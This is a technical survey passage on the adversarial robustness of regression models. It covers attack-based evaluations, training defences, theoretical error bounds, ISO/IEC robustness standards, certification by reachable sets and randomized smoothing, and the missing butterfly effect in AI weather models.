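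The sevenfold improvement on the murder data came mainly from the neighbour penalty helping the network fit the data, and had little to do with stability. The undefended network already predicted poorly on unchanged inputs, and the attack raised its error by only 9%. With the penalty, the attack raised the error by 14%, from a much lower starting point. For the turbine, the difference between 0.0132 and 0.0127 is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

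The gradient penalty did best on the malware data, where it halved the error under attack. Nguyen and Raff explain that they had let its strength grow far beyond the usual range, and that tuning set it to 29 times the attack radius. They take its weaker results elsewhere as support for their view that a regression model needs to be allowed some change in output without penalty. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that threshold, because the gradient penalty uses the slope of the squared error, which is 2|f(x) − y| times the slope of the model. If the model fits a label exactly, this penalty is 0 however steep the model is. Setting the neighbour penalty's threshold to 0 would have been a better comparison.

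The attack also treats the label as fixed, since it searches for the x′ that moves f(x′) furthest from the output recorded for x. Nguyen and Raff concede in a footnote that this assumption is "not absolutely true", but they make it because they don't know the function that generated the data. Their test therefore counts it as an error when the output follows the target, even though their penalty is designed to allow this.

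A fixed-label test should therefore include a constant model, which no attack on the inputs can affect. Nguyen and Raff don't report one, but for some tasks its error is easy to bound. The malware scores lie between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. Under attack, the undefended network's error is above 0.25, and the error with the neighbour penalty is no lower than 0.25. The compressor's decay coefficient lies between 0.95 and 1, so always answering 0.975 gives an error of at most about 0.0006, roughly a twentieth of the best defended network's error under attack. These defences reduced the damage, but at this radius they didn't make the predictions useful.

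### Later defences

In 2024, Yu and colleagues adopted Nguyen and Raff's definition of stability and attacked networks on six other tasks. On one task, estimating people's ages from photographs, their method had a typical error of 10.8 years when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255, compared with 11.1 to 12.2 years for five related methods. They report that their method did best under both attacks they tried, but on California house prices another method had a lower error under the stronger attack (0.732 against 0.755). All the methods in this comparison compress the input in some way, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on ordinary training.

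Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, treat the attacker's behaviour as uncertain. Their networks are Bayesian, which means they average predictions over a probability distribution of weights instead of using one fixed set. For one kind of defence, they train the network on an equal mix of clean inputs and randomly generated attacks. The attacks come either from several known methods or from a second network that learns to produce them.

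The other kind of method leaves training unchanged and treats each new input as possibly corrupted. It finds the training inputs that an attacker could have turned into the one received, weights them by how likely that is, and averages the predictions for them.

Arce and colleagues tested these defences on two regression tasks, predicting how tasters score wines and how much energy buildings need. The table gives the root mean squared error, with the highest error from four attacks at an ℓ2 radius of 2.

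| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, attacked | Energy, clean | Energy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 9.73 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 8.59 |
| Training on several kinds of attack | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 4.69 |
| Training on learned attacks | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 5.91 |
| Inferring the original input | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 |

Without a defence, every attack raised the network's error on wine scores from 0.75 to more than 15. Tasters score the wines from 0 to 10, so the network's answers were far outside that range. Training on learned attacks kept the error at 0.96 or below. Standard adversarial training did much worse, but Arce and colleagues used a weak version of it, with only one-step attacks.

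On the wine data, the best defence in the table does slightly worse under attack than always predicting the average score. The scores have a standard deviation of between 0.8 and 0.9, so that prediction would give an error of that size under any attack. On the energy data, where the standard deviation is about 10, inferring the original input reduces the error under attack to about a third of what predicting the average would give, so the defence preserves most of what the network learned.

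A radius of 2 may also be too large to assume that a real wine's label would stay the same. If each of the 11 chemical measurements has a standard deviation of 1, a typical wine is about √11, or 3.3, from the average wine, so the attacker can move it more than halfway to the average. The test is reasonable if somebody has falsified the measurements, but a wine that really had the changed measurements might deserve a different score.

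### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

The experiments do not show whether better training could remove the remaining error. That depends partly on how closely the model fits its training data. Large networks often fit it almost exactly, including the random noise in the recorded outputs. Statisticians call an exact fit interpolation.

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting it at all. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of inputs and p the number of parameters. Fitting n outputs generally takes about n parameters. But if a model's average squared error on the training data is below the variance of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

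√(nd/p)

To keep its Lipschitz constant near 1, a model trained on n examples with d inputs each needs about nd parameters, d times as many as it needs just to fit the data. On a data set the size of MNIST, with 60,000 examples and 784 inputs, a model with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28. Reducing that bound to 1 would take 47 million parameters. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

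The theorem's three main assumptions are that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, that the parameters are not enormous, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means roughly that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

The proof compares the probability that a single function matches the noise with the number of functions the model can represent. If a function with Lipschitz constant L is chosen before anyone sees the noise, isoperimetry implies that its output typically varies by only about L/√d from one input to another. It can therefore match the noise at n points only by luck, with probability about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p substantially different functions. For one of them to match the noise,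 e^p has to be at least about e^(nd/L²), and solving for L gives the bound.

More parameters make a smooth fit possible in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists or that training will find it. The need for nd parameters also depends on the data distribution satisfying isoperimetry. For other distributions, about n parameters may be enough, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). The bound doesn't apply to models that don't fit the noise, and these can be smooth with far fewer parameters.

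### The best possible error under attack

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change but doesn't give the resulting error. Peng and Yang calculated that error in 2025. Their rate of ε + n^(−1/3) for one input and a Lipschitz target is one case of a more general result. It is a minimax rate, which means it describes the best possible method on the target function where that method does worst. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) credits them with the first such rates for attacks on the inputs of a trained regression model with a smooth target.

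They assume that the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that no region is empty or extremely crowded. The noise must not produce extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. The target has a smoothness s. For s = 1 it is Lipschitz, and for s = 2 its slopes are Lipschitz too. If s is at least 1, the best achievable average squared fixed-label error is of the order of

ε² + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

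As before, more data reduces only the second term. For rougher targets, with s below 1, the first term becomes ε^(2s), which is larger.

The attack makes little difference until ε² reaches the size of the second term. With 1,000 examples, this happens at a radius of about 0.1 for a Lipschitz target with one input, and about 0.06 if s = 2. A smoother target is easier to learn, so a smaller attack can dominate the error. With ten inputs and s = 1, the radius is about 0.56, because the error without an attack is large.

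Peng and Yang also construct a method that achieves this rate without adversarial training. It divides the input range into cells and fits a polynomial in each cell to the nearby training data. The usual neighbourhood width works for small attacks, but for larger ones the width should grow in proportion to ε. A second version does not require ε or s to be known in advance, and its error is higher by at most a logarithmic factor.

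### The cost of fitting the noise

This method smooths over the noise in the training data. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (January 2026), Peng and Yang studied methods that interpolate, meaning they fit this noise exactly. Interpolation need not do harm when there is no attack. A model can follow a good smooth estimate almost everywhere and jump to the recorded output only in a tiny neighbourhood of each training input. Like the isolated errors in Peng and Yang's earlier example, these spikes barely affect the average error, which falls as fast as it would without interpolation as the training data grows.

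An attacker can move an input into a spike. Suppose a training record lists a kitten of 1.05 kilograms with a dose of 13 milligrams, although the correct dose is 10.5. A model that interpolates returns 13 at that weight. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can make the model return 13 for any kitten between 0.95 and 1.15 kilograms.

Peng and Yang allow the model to miss each recorded output by up to a gap g, where g = 0 means exact interpolation. They prove that the best achievable error is the earlier rate plus a third term:

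the average over x of the expected value of max (|noise| − g)², over the training inputs within ε of x

The attacker in effect picks the noisiest training input within reach, and g reduces the damage. Training inputs whose noise is smaller than g add nothing.

The size of this term depends on how many training inputs are within reach, which is roughly proportional to nεᵈ. If the noise is normally distributed and g is 0 or a small multiple of the noise's standard deviation, there are three cases. When nεᵈ is close to 0, most inputs have no training input nearby, and the extra error is proportional to nεᵈ. Once nεᵈ reaches about 1, the error no longer falls to zero as more data is added. When nεᵈ is larger still, the error grows with its logarithm, and a model that always returns 0 eventually does better.

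More data can therefore make an interpolating model worse, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". For example, suppose a model has one input variable, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01. With 100 training examples, about 2 are within ε of a typical input, and the larger of their two noise values is about 1 standard deviation. With 1,000 examples, about 20 are within ε and the largest noise value is about 2 standard deviations. With 10,000, about 200 are within ε and the largest is about 3 standard deviations.

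Interpolation does not increase the error if the gap g is at least a certain multiple of √(log n), which is about the size of the largest noise value in the sample. Peng and Yang call this low interpolation, but a model that ignores the noise completely would usually satisfy the condition too. If g grows more slowly than √(log n), the error under all but the smallest attacks falls more slowly than any power of n.

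These results cover every interpolating method, so neither a better network design nor extra parameters can avoid the instability. If two training inputs are 0.001 apart and their recorded outputs differ by 1, any function that fits both has a slope of at least 1,000 somewhere between them. Bubeck and Sellke's result allows smooth interpolation because training inputs can be far apart in many dimensions.

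An interpolating model's error from noise also doesn't depend on using a fixed label. At a training input, the model returns the recorded output, which differs from the correct one by the noise, so the target-relative error includes this difference too. By contrast, the ε² term arises because the label stays fixed while the target changes.

Nguyen and Raff's threshold has a weakness when training inputs are close together, because the difference between neighbouring outputs is then mostly noise. If two kittens' weights differ by 1 gram and their recorded doses differ by 1 milligram, the penalty allows the output to change by 1 milligram within a gram. In dense, noisy data, the penalty therefore permits the spikes that make interpolation harmful.

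Peng and Yang's simulations agree with the theory. They compared a method that smooths over the noise with one that interpolates exactly, on a target with one input between −2 and 2. With 80 training examples and no attack, the two methods had similar errors (0.072 for smoothing and 0.093 for interpolation). An attack with ε = 0.05 raised the errors to 0.158 and 0.827. On another target, under an attack with ε = 0.1, increasing the training data from 80 to 300 examples reduced the smoothing method's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating method's from 1.233 to 2.246.

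They also trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the network fitted the training data more and more closely, but its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its error under attack with ε = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Part of the error under attack arises because the label stays fixed when the attack changes a car's weight, even though a car that is heavier by a tenth of the full range does use more fuel. But the true relation between weight and fuel economy didn't change during training, so it can't explain the increase.

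The error under attack grew less with all seven inputs than with two. This fits the theory, because the same number of training cars is spread more thinly in seven dimensions. If the cars were spread evenly, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 would contain about 12 of the 300 with two inputs and almost certainly none with seven.

Peng and Yang suggest that interpolation may be a key reason deep networks in general are fragile, but the evidence is weaker for images. With 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the radius at which the error stops falling is on the order of 60,000^(−1/784), or about 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, far larger than the changes in the 2013 experiments. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the relevant radius may be smaller, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The third term also vanishes when the recorded outputs contain no noise. A network fitted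 to exact simulation results can still have spikes between its training inputs, but noise doesn't cause them.

For noisy data, the simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. In the two-input experiment, the median ordinary error was lowest after 30 passes through the data and the median error under attack after 20. A developer who stops when the ordinary error is lowest has therefore trained the network too long to minimize error under attack.

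## Who decides how much output change is acceptable, and how is it proved?

Better training can reduce a regression model's error under attack, but how small the error has to be depends on what people use the output for. An aircraft that flies 10 degrees off course ends up about 17 kilometres to one side after 100 kilometres. A solar panel turned 10 degrees away from the sun loses only about 1.5% of the direct light.

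### From a landing pad to a tolerance

Suppose a delivery drone uses a network to estimate its position from camera images, and must land on a pad with a radius of 1 metre. Its legs reach 0.6 metres from its centre, so the centre must come down within 0.4 metres of the middle of the pad. Wind and imperfect steering can together put the drone 0.15 metres off target, which leaves 0.25 metres for errors in the position estimate.

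The tolerance δ is smaller than 0.25 metres, because the total error also includes the network's error on the unchanged image (e) and the change in the correct output within the ball (M). If e is at most 0.10 metres and M is 0.05 metres, the output may change by at most 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10 metres. The machine learning engineer can measure e, but the other numbers have to come from people who know the pad, the drone and the weather.

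Researchers often choose δ without such a calculation. Einziger and colleagues tested models of house prices in King County, USA, with a tolerance of $100,000, but give no reason for this figure. Their ε let every measurement of floor or land area change by 160 square feet. If such a change can alter a house's correct price by up to $40,000, a model that is always within $30,000 of the correct price can change its output by up to $40,000 + 2 × $30,000 = $100,000. No model with that accuracy would then exceed the tolerance. The buyer or the bank must decide whether an error of $30,000 is acceptable.

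### What the standards ask for

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) is a technical report that gives background. It is the first part of a series by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". A model that always gives the same output can meet this definition at a low level of performance, so somebody has to specify the level. In the report's workflow, the first step is to choose the robustness goals and the measures for testing them, which the people affected may then have to approve. According to the report, the goals are specific to each case because organizations have different needs. It also lists performance measures for interpolation, its term for tasks such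 as regression, separately from those for classification.

The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full standard on proving robustness mathematically. It has one criterion for outputs that should stay the same and another for outputs that may vary.

| | Stability criterion | Sensitivity criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether the output stays the same | How much the output varies |
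| What its user must state | The ranges of inputs and outputs, and the stability expected | The range of inputs and the largest variation allowed |
| Tasks it suits best | Decisions, such as classification | Interpolation and regression |

The separation isn't strict, since the standard also describes a stability criterion for regression. But ISO/IEC consider stability well suited to inputs whose expected answers are known to be similar, which amounts to requiring a small M. They note that a sensitivity criterion for regression often allows a proof against the correct answers themselves.

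The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies, but a note in its definitions describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". This seems to be a mistake, presumably for "more likely".

The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical tests and was a draft for comment in December 2025. In it, ISO/IEC ask developers to consider whether a changed input should leave the output unchanged or may alter it within a limit. Developers must set their thresholds before the test, based on the task, the use case and established good practice, and justify them in writing. If they set no threshold at the start of the project, they may set one later in light of the model's baseline performance. This exception is risky because a threshold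 based on what the model can do may not be safe.

None of this settles exactly how much output change the drone's developers should accept. In industries where a failure can kill, agreement on such questions usually takes years. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, list robustness among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars. They argue that new practices should develop as existing safety standards did, through gradual agreement between engineers, regulators and other experts.

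The 2023 standard also describes a reachability criterion, which avoids choosing δ by applying to the whole system over many steps. For example, an aircraft's collision-avoidance network must never let the aircraft collide. For the drone, the requirement would be to always land on the pad. Nobody would have to divide the 0.4 metres among wind, steering and position error in advance, but the proof would need a mathematical model of the wind and the steering.

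### Bounding every reachable output

Once someone has chosen ε and δ, one way to prove stability is to calculate a range that contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the ball. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer.

For example, suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU units, which compute max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x). The output is their sum, which equals |x − 1|. If x is between 0.9 and 1.1, each unit is between 0 and 0.1, so the simple method gives an output range of 0 to 0.2. The true range is 0 to 0.1, because the two units are never both positive. If the original input is x = 1 and δ = 0.15, the network is stable, but the simple method can't prove it.

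Kopetzki and Günnemann use zonotopes to track how the units depend on each other. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, called generators. It contains every point reachable from the centre by moving along each generator, forwards or backwards, by up to its full length. In the example, the two units' values before ReLU form a line segment, which is the zonotope with centre (0, 0) and the single generator (0.1, −0.1).

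A layer's weights map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. ReLU can then produce a shape that isn't a zonotope, so Kopetzki and Günnemann split the zonotope according to which values are negative and enclose each piece in a new zonotope. In the example, this gives the exact output range of 0 to 0.1. If k units in a layer can be either on or off, there may be 2ᵏ pieces, so for larger networks Kopetzki and Günnemann limit the number of zonotopes and accept a looser range.

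They also calculate an inner set, which contains only outputs the network can definitely produce. The network is stable if the outer set stays within the tolerance and unstable if the inner set goes beyond it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Zonotopes can also describe more realistic changes than a ball. A change in lighting may brighten all the pixels together, which a zonotope can represent with a single generator. An ℓ∞ ball needs one generator for each pixel and includes many patterns that no change in lighting could cause.

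Because this method gives the outputs themselves, one can compare them with the correct outputs as well as with f(x). But a model can have the correct range of outputs and still be wrong for individual inputs. For kittens between 0.9 and 1.1 kilograms, the correct dose ranges from 9 to 11 milligrams. The model 20 − 10x has the same range, yet its output for the lightest kitten is 11 milligrams when the correct dose is 9. To rule out such a model, one has to bound the difference f(x′) − f*(x′), which requires a formula for the correct dose or at least limits on it at each weight.

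### Checking every combination of branches

Models built from decision trees allow an exact check. Suppose a house-price model adds the outputs of two trees. The first gives $200,000 for a house under 1,000 square feet and $260,000 for a larger one. The second gives $60,000 for the smaller house and $0 for the larger one. Each tree's output can change by $60,000, but the total is always $260,000. A method that bounds each tree separately would overestimate how much the total can change.

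Einziger and colleagues avoid the problem by translating the whole model into a logical formula. Each leaf of a tree becomes a statement that the input meets every condition on the path to that leaf and that the tree returns the leaf's value. For each tree, one of these statements must be true, and the model's output is the sum of the trees' values. They then add the conditions for a counterexample, an x′ within ε of x whose output differs from f(x) by at least δ.

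A program called a solver looks for an x′ that satisfies the whole formula. If it proves none exists, the model is stable at x. To save time, Einziger and colleagues first remove every leaf that no input in the ball can reach.

The solver was tested on 200 houses, with models of 50 to 500 trees and a limit of 10 minutes per house. It finished every case for models with fewer than 500 trees, but ran out of time on 16% of cases for models with 500. Digit classification was harder for the solver. With 100 trees of depth 10 and a change of one grey level per pixel, it ran out of time on 60% of the images.

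The house-price models all fitted the data about equally well, explaining between 84% and 88% of the variation in prices, but those with more or deeper trees were stable at fewer houses. A developer could therefore choose shallower trees and gain stability with little loss of accuracy.

### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing, which gives classifiers a certificate by majority vote, can use an average in regression. The smoothed model is

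g(x) = average of f(x + e)

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. If all of f's outputs lie in an interval of length R, the following steps limit how fast g can change.

Let u be a direction of length 1. Differentiating the formula for the Gaussian distribution shows that the slope of g in that direction is the average of f(x + e)·(u·e)/σ². Subtracting the midpoint of the interval from f doesn't change this average, because u·e is 0 on average. After the subtraction, f is never further than R/2 from 0. The average size of u·e is σ√(2/π), so

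slope of g ≤ (R/2) · σ√(2/π) / σ² = R / (σ√(2π))

This holds at every input and in every direction, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most R/(σ√(2π)) under the ℓ2 norm. If the output is an angle with a range of 180 degrees and σ = 0.25, this bound is about 287 degrees per unit of input change. Dividing a tolerance of 10 degrees by 287 gives a certified radius of 0.035.

No better constant is possible if we know only R and σ about the model. If f jumps from one end of its range to the other across a plane, the slope of g on that plane is exactly R/(σ√(2π)).

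As with classifiers, more noise gives a larger radius but can make the model less accurate. For f(x) = x², the average output over noisy inputs is x² + σ², so even a perfect model becomes wrong by σ². Averaging can also fail for angles. If half the noisy copies give 179 degrees and half give −179, which are almost the same direction, their average is 0, the opposite direction.

### Using more than the range

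Most models vary much less under noise than their full range allows. The method in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* therefore measures the variance C of f's outputs under the noise. At a distance r from x, the average can differ from g(x) by at most

√C · √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Setting this equal to δ gives the certified radius r = σ√(ln(1 + δ²/C)).

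The formula has to allow for the possibility that all the variation lies in one direction, in which case g could have a slope of √C/σ there. The higher-order method can rule this out by also estimating G, the length of g's gradient at x. The largest possible change then becomes

√(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + rG

The last term is the change that the measured slope predicts, and the rest allows for curvature. The method needs only the gradient's length, because the worst input change is in the gradient's direction.

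Suppose that in the angle example the outputs have a standard deviation of 20 degrees under the noise, g has a slope of 20 degrees per unit, σ = 0.25, and δ = 10 degrees. The three calculations then give different radii for the same model.

| What is known about the model | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Range of 180 degrees | 0.035 |
| Standard deviation under noise | 0.118 |
| Standard deviation and slope | 0.168 |

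A further version of the method adds the average output and the limits of the range, and finds the radius numerically.

Its main competitors are two methods that Rekavandi and colleagues published in 2024 and 2025. According to *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, both methods define a range of acceptable outputs and estimate the probability that f's output under noise falls inside it. This works for any distribution of outputs, but it ignores how far inside or outside the range each output is. The 2024 method, α-smoothing, also discards the most extreme outputs before averaging.

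The comparison used 100 images of rotated MNIST digits. A network estimated each digit's angle, between −180 and 180 degrees, and the tolerance was 10 degrees. Each method used the noise level that gave it the largest average radius. In the last column, an image counts only if the prediction is also within 10 degrees of the correct angle.

| Method | Noise σ | Average certified radius | Correct and certified to 0.15 |
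|---|---|---|---|
| Average, variance and range | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% |
| The same as the first, plus slope | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% |

The slope accounts for most of the difference because it lets the method benefit from heavy noise. With σ at 0.5 or above, α-smoothing couldn't certify any image. With a range of 360 degrees and σ = 0.75, the simple Lipschitz bound gives a radius of 0.052, about a quarter of 0.210. Even the larger radius is small, allowing every pixel to change by just under two steps on the 0–255 scale, or a single pixel by about a fifth of the way from black to white.

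The two kinds of method also offer different guarantees. Both used a "success probability" of 0.9, but for α-smoothing this is the required probability of an acceptable output, while for the higher-order method it is the confidence in the estimates of variance and slope. These estimates rely on an approximation that is exact only in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies, so the stated confidence isn't strictly guaranteed with a finite number of copies.

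For 2 of the 100 images, an attack on the higher-order method at σ = 0.5 moved the output beyond the tolerance from inside the certified radius, so those two certificates were wrong. In the worse case, the attack needed only 39% of that radius. For 18 images, it found no violation within a distance of 5. For the other 82, the distance it needed was on average 3.4 times the certified radius, so most certificates were cautious.

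A second test estimated people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. The average radius was 2.15 for the higher-order method and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of the 100 photographs. Both methods used noise of 0.75 on colour values between 0 and 1, which hides much of a face. A model that gave nearly the same age for every noisy photograph would get even larger radii, so the radii mean little without the smoothed model's accuracy.

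### Measuring instead of proving

Levene and Harris give an upper bound, θ, on the mean squared error under random noise. The bound holds with a chosen probability, 95% in their experiments. The user decides whether the bound is acceptable after seeing it, rather than choosing a tolerance in advance. The square root of θ is easier to judge because it is in the units of the output.

The method works with any model and needs only its outputs. Levene and Harris scale the noise to each input's standard deviation, so the inputs' units don't matter. They leave categories such as gender unchanged, because changing them would describe a different person. They also plot θ against the noise level, which shows where the network's error starts to grow quickly.

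But θ doesn't limit the error at any single input. With 31 records, an error of 20 on one record and none on the others gives a mean squared error of 12.9, about the same as an error of 3.6 on every record. θ also gives no protection against an attacker, who would not choose changes at random.

One of the data sets shows the difference between a corrupted reading and a changed case. The network predicts the cancer death rate from the calendar year alone, using 31 records. If these are consecutive years, their standard deviation is about 9 years, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the input by four or five years. The test still compares the prediction with the death rate in the original year. Part of the measured error may therefore come from a real change in the death rate, which the network should predict.

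### Which output is the reference?

All these methods measure how close an output stays to a reference, but the reference varies. Here f is the original model, g is its smoothed version and y is the recorded correct output at x.

| Method | Output at the changed input | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | f(x′) | f(x), or any chosen range |
| Exact check of trees | f(x′) | f(x) |
| Rekavandi and colleagues | g(x′) | f(x) |
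| Higher-order smoothing | g(x′) | g(x) |
| θ | f(x′), with random noise | y |

Levene and Harris also define a second measure, which compares f(x′) with f(x) instead of y.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* objects to measuring a smoothed model g against the base model's output f(x), because g is the model in use. Changing the reference to g(x) in the earlier methods would invalidate their proofs. A guarantee relative to f(x) can still be useful, but the developer has to add f's error at x to the bound, rather than g's.

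Confusing the two can make a system unsafe even if the certificate is correct. Suppose the drone's developers smooth their network and prove that g's output changes by at most 0.10 metres from g(x). They had allowed 0.10 metres for the original network's error on unchanged images, but smoothing has raised this error to 0.12 metres. Adding the 0.10 metres of output change and 0.05 metres for the change in the correct position gives a total of up to 0.27 metres. This exceeds the 0.25 metres available, so the drone could miss the pad.

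## What if the correct output should change sharply?

The correct dose in the kitten example rises steadily with weight. But in some real regression tasks, such as weather forecasting, two inputs that look almost the same can have very different correct outputs. A model that is accurate for both has to change its output nearly as much as the correct output changes.

An AI weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere and returns its state some hours later. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input. Pangu-Weather, released in 2023, describes the atmosphere by five quantities at 13 levels and four more at the surface, on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, so its input and output each contain about 72 million numbers. It was trained on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Models of this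 kind now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on many standard measures and need far less computation.

### Errors that grow faster when they are smaller

Suppose that in an ordinary chaotic system, an error in the initial state doubles once a day, whatever its size. Halving the initial error then always adds a day to the forecast, so with good enough measurements one could forecast as far ahead as one liked.

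The butterfly effect, in the strict sense meteorologists use, is worse because it puts a fixed limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach. Suppose the error's last doubling before a forecast becomes useless takes 4 days, the one before it 2 days, the one before that 1 day, and so on. The total, 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …, never exceeds 8 days. Halving an already tiny error gains only minutes, and no measurement can extend the forecast past the eighth day. In this idealised case, the correct eight-day forecast has no Lipschitz constant, because the output changes by a fixed amount however small the input change is.

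Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages in which tiny errors make the weather unpredictable. The errors first grow in thunderstorms and other areas of rising moist air, where they completely rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread through waves and through air flowing away from the cloud tops. Finally, they grow into differences between whole weather systems, and after about two weeks even the largest patterns are unpredictable.

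Today's forecasts start with errors so large that they go straight to the third stage, where errors grow at a fairly constant rate. The first two stages would dominate only if initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

### Pangu-Weather hardly reacts to tiny changes

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compares Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model that the German weather service uses. Selz and Craig started five forecasts from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. The differences were as large as the uncertainty in current measurements in one experiment, and a thousandth of that size in the other.

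They used the variance of the wind at a height of about 9 kilometres to measure how far apart the forecasts were. The square roots of their results give the factor by which differences in wind speed grew over three days.

| Initial differences | ICON | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Present uncertainty | about 2 | 1.5 |
| A thousandth of it | roughly 500 | 1.8 |

ICON and Pangu-Weather magnify initial differences by roughly the same amount when those differences are the size of present errors, but ICON magnifies tiny differences several hundred times more than Pangu-Weather does. Cutting the initial error to a thousandth of its present size therefore brings ICON's forecasts only a few times closer together after three days, while Pangu-Weather's are nearly a thousand times closer.

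A stability test with tiny input changes would rank Pangu-Weather far above ICON. If ICON is right, that ranking is backwards, because a tiny change would push the real atmosphere further from its original course than Pangu-Weather predicts. Checking this directly would require a second Earth, identical except for the tiny change, as Selz and Craig point out. The evidence that small differences grow quickly therefore comes from theory and physics-based models, which agree with one another but are not observations of the real atmosphere.

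### Noise that looks like sensitivity

Selz and Craig's 2026 study covers six AI models with very different designs: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM computes large-scale air flow from physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest. They looked for six signs of the butterfly effect, including fast early growth of small errors, error growth in rainy areas and a limit on how far ahead one can forecast.

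Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed none of the signs. The other four models showed some fast early growth when they ran on graphics processors, the usual hardware for AI. On ordinary processors, the growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's differences shrank to about a fifth. The growth came from rounding errors and similar numerical noise, and it was spread evenly over the map instead of following the rain. GenCast produced the same kind of noise, but Selz and Craig could not run it on an ordinary processor.

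Rounding errors matter to anyone who measures stability by changing the input and comparing outputs. If the change is smaller than these errors, the comparison measures the hardware's rounding instead of the model's stability. In ordinary forecasting, they are too small to matter.

They looked for a limit on forecasting by repeating the experiment with ten sizes of initial error and running the forecasts for 45 days. ICON's forecasts became too uncertain after 12 to 13 days at most, however small the initial error. The models without numerical noise had no such limit. Every reduction in the error extended their forecasts by as much as the one before, down to the smallest error tested. Anyone using these models to decide whether better satellites are worth the money would overestimate how much very accurate measurements can improve forecasts.

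Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect currently harms everyday forecasts. They say it might in rare situations, such as when a tropical storm moves into the middle latitudes and small errors spread upwards unusually fast.

### Corrupted readings of the atmosphere

Selz and Craig's explanation resembles the example of the vet with inaccurate scales. The weather states in the training data are themselves estimates, with errors about a thousand times larger than the tiny changes in the experiment, so the data contains no examples of what a tiny change does. Most of the models also learn by minimising a squared or absolute error, which favours forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. If many real atmospheres could have produced the same estimated state, the best single forecast is roughly the average of their futures. Changing the estimate by a thousandth of its uncertainty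 hardly changes which atmospheres are possible, so it should hardly change the forecast.

On this account, Pangu-Weather's stability is correct for its actual task. Its input is always a noisy reading of the atmosphere, and the average future given a noisy reading varies more smoothly with the input than the future of an exactly known atmosphere does. The same network gives the wrong answer when a tiny difference between two inputs is meant to represent a real difference in the atmosphere.

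### Shorter steps, shorter forecasts

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a broader cause in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Training data always leaves out some of the atmosphere, such as small clouds, quick changes and quantities that nobody recorded. They call this coarse-graining. Errors grow fastest in the missing parts, so a model trained without those parts has slower error growth. It can still learn their average effect on large weather systems. The paper is an August 2026 preprint, so other researchers may yet find problems with it.

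Pangu-Weather is a convenient test case because it consists of four separate networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally use the 24-hour network as much as possible and the others only to fill the gaps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each unmodified network on its own, from one starting date a month in 2020 and 2021, with 16 slightly different initial states for each date.

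With the 24-hour network, small differences grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. They grew faster as the step became shorter, and with the 1-hour network their growth came close to ICON's. But the forecasts became much worse, falling from 9.3 useful days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 with the 1-hour network. A forecast counts as useful here while its pattern of departures from normal conditions correlates at 0.6 or more with the pattern that occurred. The comparison uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large weather systems.

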